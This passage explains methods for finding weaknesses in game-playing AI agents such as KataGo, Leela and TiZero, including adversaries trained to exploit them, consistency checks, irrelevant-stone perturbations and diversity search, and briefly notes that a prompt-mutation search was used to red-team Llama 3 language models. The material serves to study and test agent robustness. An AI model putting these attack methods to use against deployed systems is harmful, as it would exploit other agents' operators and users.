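| Ring adversary, trained with the ban on | 1,048 of 1,048 | 1,000 of 1,000 |

Each row shows how the rule affects one attack. The ban stops the passing attack but does not affect the ring attack, so the weakness to rings must have another cause. An attack that wins with a rule on and loses with it off depends on that rule. The seki adversary showed this pattern.

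The tester can check separately whether the rule makes the agent safer overall by comparing how often each attack beats the version it trained on. Here both attacks won nearly every game, so the ban did not make KataGo hard to beat, but training a successful attack took far more compute with the ban in place.

Against an agent using 4,096 visits, the ring adversary's win rate was 1.6 points higher with the ban off. The standard error of the difference is about 0.8 points, so the gap could be due to chance or a slight benefit from the ban.

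An attack may also fail against the second version for reasons unrelated to the rule, because these adversaries fit one opponent so closely. The tester can check for this by making a change that should be harmless, such as adding a few more visits, and seeing whether the attack still works. A stronger test is to stop a game at the point where the rule first changes a move, then continue from there both with the rule on and with it off. Wang and colleagues did something similar with their seki position.

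Testers cannot make this comparison for learned habits, because retraining changes an agent in many ways at once, as it did with Leela after its counter was fixed.

### Looking for contradictions

Other methods don't require the tester to suspect a particular rule. One is to ask the agent related questions and look for answers that can't all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general form as

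P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here the x's are positions, f is the agent's evaluation, P is a relation between the positions, and Q is a relation their evaluations must satisfy when P holds. In the rook ending above, P would be that the positions have the same board and both counts are below 70, and Q would be that their scores are equal.

They tested Leela at 400 visits per position with four such rules. Playing the only legal move, or the move Leela recommends, should not change the evaluation. Neither should swapping the colours and turning the board round or, in positions without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board.

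Leela's scores ranged from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often its two scores differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

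Large errors were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because Black had allowed a mating attack. Using eight times as many visits reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the positions that had produced the largest contradictions. At 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as random sampling did, but fewer small ones, because it selected for large differences. The team also found contradictions in Stockfish, both with its neural network and with its older hand-written evaluation.

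A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know the right one. It doesn't show which answer is wrong or why. Most of Leela's failures probably come from its network, not from fallback rules.

Some rules, however, would produce a recognisable pattern in the scores. Suppose a program scores a draw as −c pawns for whichever side it is choosing a move for. In a dead drawn position with one legal move, the player to move gets a score of −c. After that move, the other player gets −c, so the first player's score becomes +c. The only-legal-move check would therefore show a gap of 2c.

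### Adding stones that should not matter

A related test is to add something irrelevant to the board and check whether the agent's move gets worse. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in Go by adding one stone, or one of each colour, to positions from recorded games.

It is hard to ensure that the added stones don't matter. Lan and colleagues checked this with a strong program using 800 visits. They called a stone meaningless if adding it, with the same player still to move, changed the program's estimate of the winning chances by no more than a small threshold. They also placed stones only inside one side's territory, where people can easily see that a stone achieves nothing. The test counted as a success if the agent chose a good move in the original position and a clearly inferior one in the altered position.

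The examiner also relied on a neural network, so it could make the same mistake as the agent. Lan and colleagues therefore made it consider the move that had been best before the stones were added.

With two added stones, the attack misled KataGo at 50 visits in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Against networks without search, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. In one example, KataGo had been about to capture a large white group. After the change, it saved four black stones instead and let the group live. Amateur players checked a set of examples and agreed that the agent's move was obviously inferior in 90% of them.

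Wang and colleagues object that the altered history is unrealistic. KataGo's network takes recent moves as input as well as the board, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. They also note that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The objection shows that an opponent can't win this way, because no legal play lets one player place the other's stones. It matters less for diagnosis, because the mistakes still show that the agent's choice can depend on something irrelevant. The cause could be the stones or the strange move history. A tester could separate the two by giving the agent the altered board with a more plausible sequence of earlier moves.

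### Mapping many failures at once

Attackers trained only to win tend to settle on one trick, while the search method MADRID collects many different failures. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) applies MADRID to TiZero, a program that learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of large-scale training.

MADRID searches for starting positions of the players and the ball in which some other program does better than TiZero. It divides the field into 160 cells according to where the ball is, and keeps a separate map for each of 51 comparison programs. These were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple hand-written bots. The search repeats four steps:

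1. Pick a stored starting position and its comparison program.
2. Shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Let the comparison program play TiZero from there, then let TiZero play itself.
4. Store the new position if its cell is empty or if TiZero does worse there than in the one already stored.

To measure how badly TiZero does, Samvelyan and colleagues use

V(comparison program against TiZero) − V(TiZero against TiZero)

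where V is 1 if the first side scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if nobody scores within 128 time steps. A full match lasts 3,000. They average over four attempts. If the comparison program scores in three of them and TiZero never scores against itself, the result is 0.75.

TiZero did slightly better than the comparison programs from random starting positions. In about 90% of the positions MADRID found, a nominally weaker program did better than TiZero, and the comparison programs scored about 70% of the time. TiZero passed to clearly offside players, shot from poor angles and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal.

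Most of these failures are not yet exploits, because an opponent can't choose where all the players stand. The most promising one for an attacker is TiZero's defence against slow runners, because an opponent can slow down at any time. TiZero's players always sprint and try to block an opponent instead of tackling, so someone moving slowly with the ball can walk past three defenders and score. TiZero learned to always sprint, although the behaviour looks like a hand-written rule.

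A chess version could use the fifty-move counter and the material balance in place of the ball's position. It would show which combinations of the two lead to bad concessions, provided the tester checked that games can reach those combinations. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extends the approach to language models with a search that alters prompts to find many different kinds that produce unwanted answers. According to the thesis, developers have used this method to test the Llama 3 models.

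### Learning to beat one agent

In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues freeze the agent and train an opponent against it, much as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. This method, called approximate best response, doesn't require the tester to set up positions. If the tester can see only the agent's moves and not its policy, a second network can learn to imitate those moves, though this weakens the attack.

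Like local best response in poker, this method gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In small games where Timbers and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly, the method found about 95% or more of it. In no-limit poker, it won 1.26 big blinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. Local best response had won at most 0.76 from the original when it could act in every round, but 4.02 with restrictions that its designers had tuned by hand. The learned opponent therefore probably missed at least two-thirds of the available winnings.

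One test in Go compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value network learned. The weaker version won only 23% of the games between them but was harder to exploit. An opponent trained to exploit them beat the weaker version in about 20% of games and the stronger version in about 40%. A developer who kept whichever version won the match would have kept the more exploitable one.

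Those figures were far too low. When Timbers and colleagues began training against an agent with a single visit and raised the number of visits in stages to 800, they reached a win rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published graph as showing a win rate of 90% against the agent without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that the agent with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

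A tester can't tell from the win rate alone why the agent loses. The tester has to look through the game records for a common cause and then check it, for instance by switching a rule off. The opponent's training record also shows how hard the weakness was to find. In the small poker game Leduc hold'em, a program that always folds is about as exploitable as one that plays an approximate equilibrium, but the trained opponent learned to beat the always-folding program much sooner.

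This training takes millions of positions, more than anyone could collect by playing on a public server. A tester with no copy of the agent can instead develop an attack on a similar program and then try it on the agent. That worked for the ring attack, which people have since used against FineArt, Sai and other Go programs. If the attack fails, the agent may have different weaknesses.

### When a search finds nothing

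Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games against an attacker and loses none. If its true chance of losing each game were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^1000. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the agent loses fewer than about 0.3% of its games. For other numbers of games without a loss, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number.

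This limit holds only for the same opponent and settings. With the ban on passing, KataGo had such a record against the passing adversary, but it lost every game to the ring adversary. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. A predictable program may repeat the same few games, and the repeats add no new evidence.

Games against ordinary opponents are even less useful for finding a rare trigger. If the trigger comes up by chance in one game in 10,000, a test of 1,000 games will miss it about 90% of the time, but an opponent who knows how to cause it can do so in every game.

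A targeted search can also find weaknesses that random sampling or ordinary play misses. At 1,600 visits, random sampling found no pair of Leela's outputs that differed by more than 1, but one of three runs of the genetic algorithm found at least one. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either the passing or the ring weakness before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.
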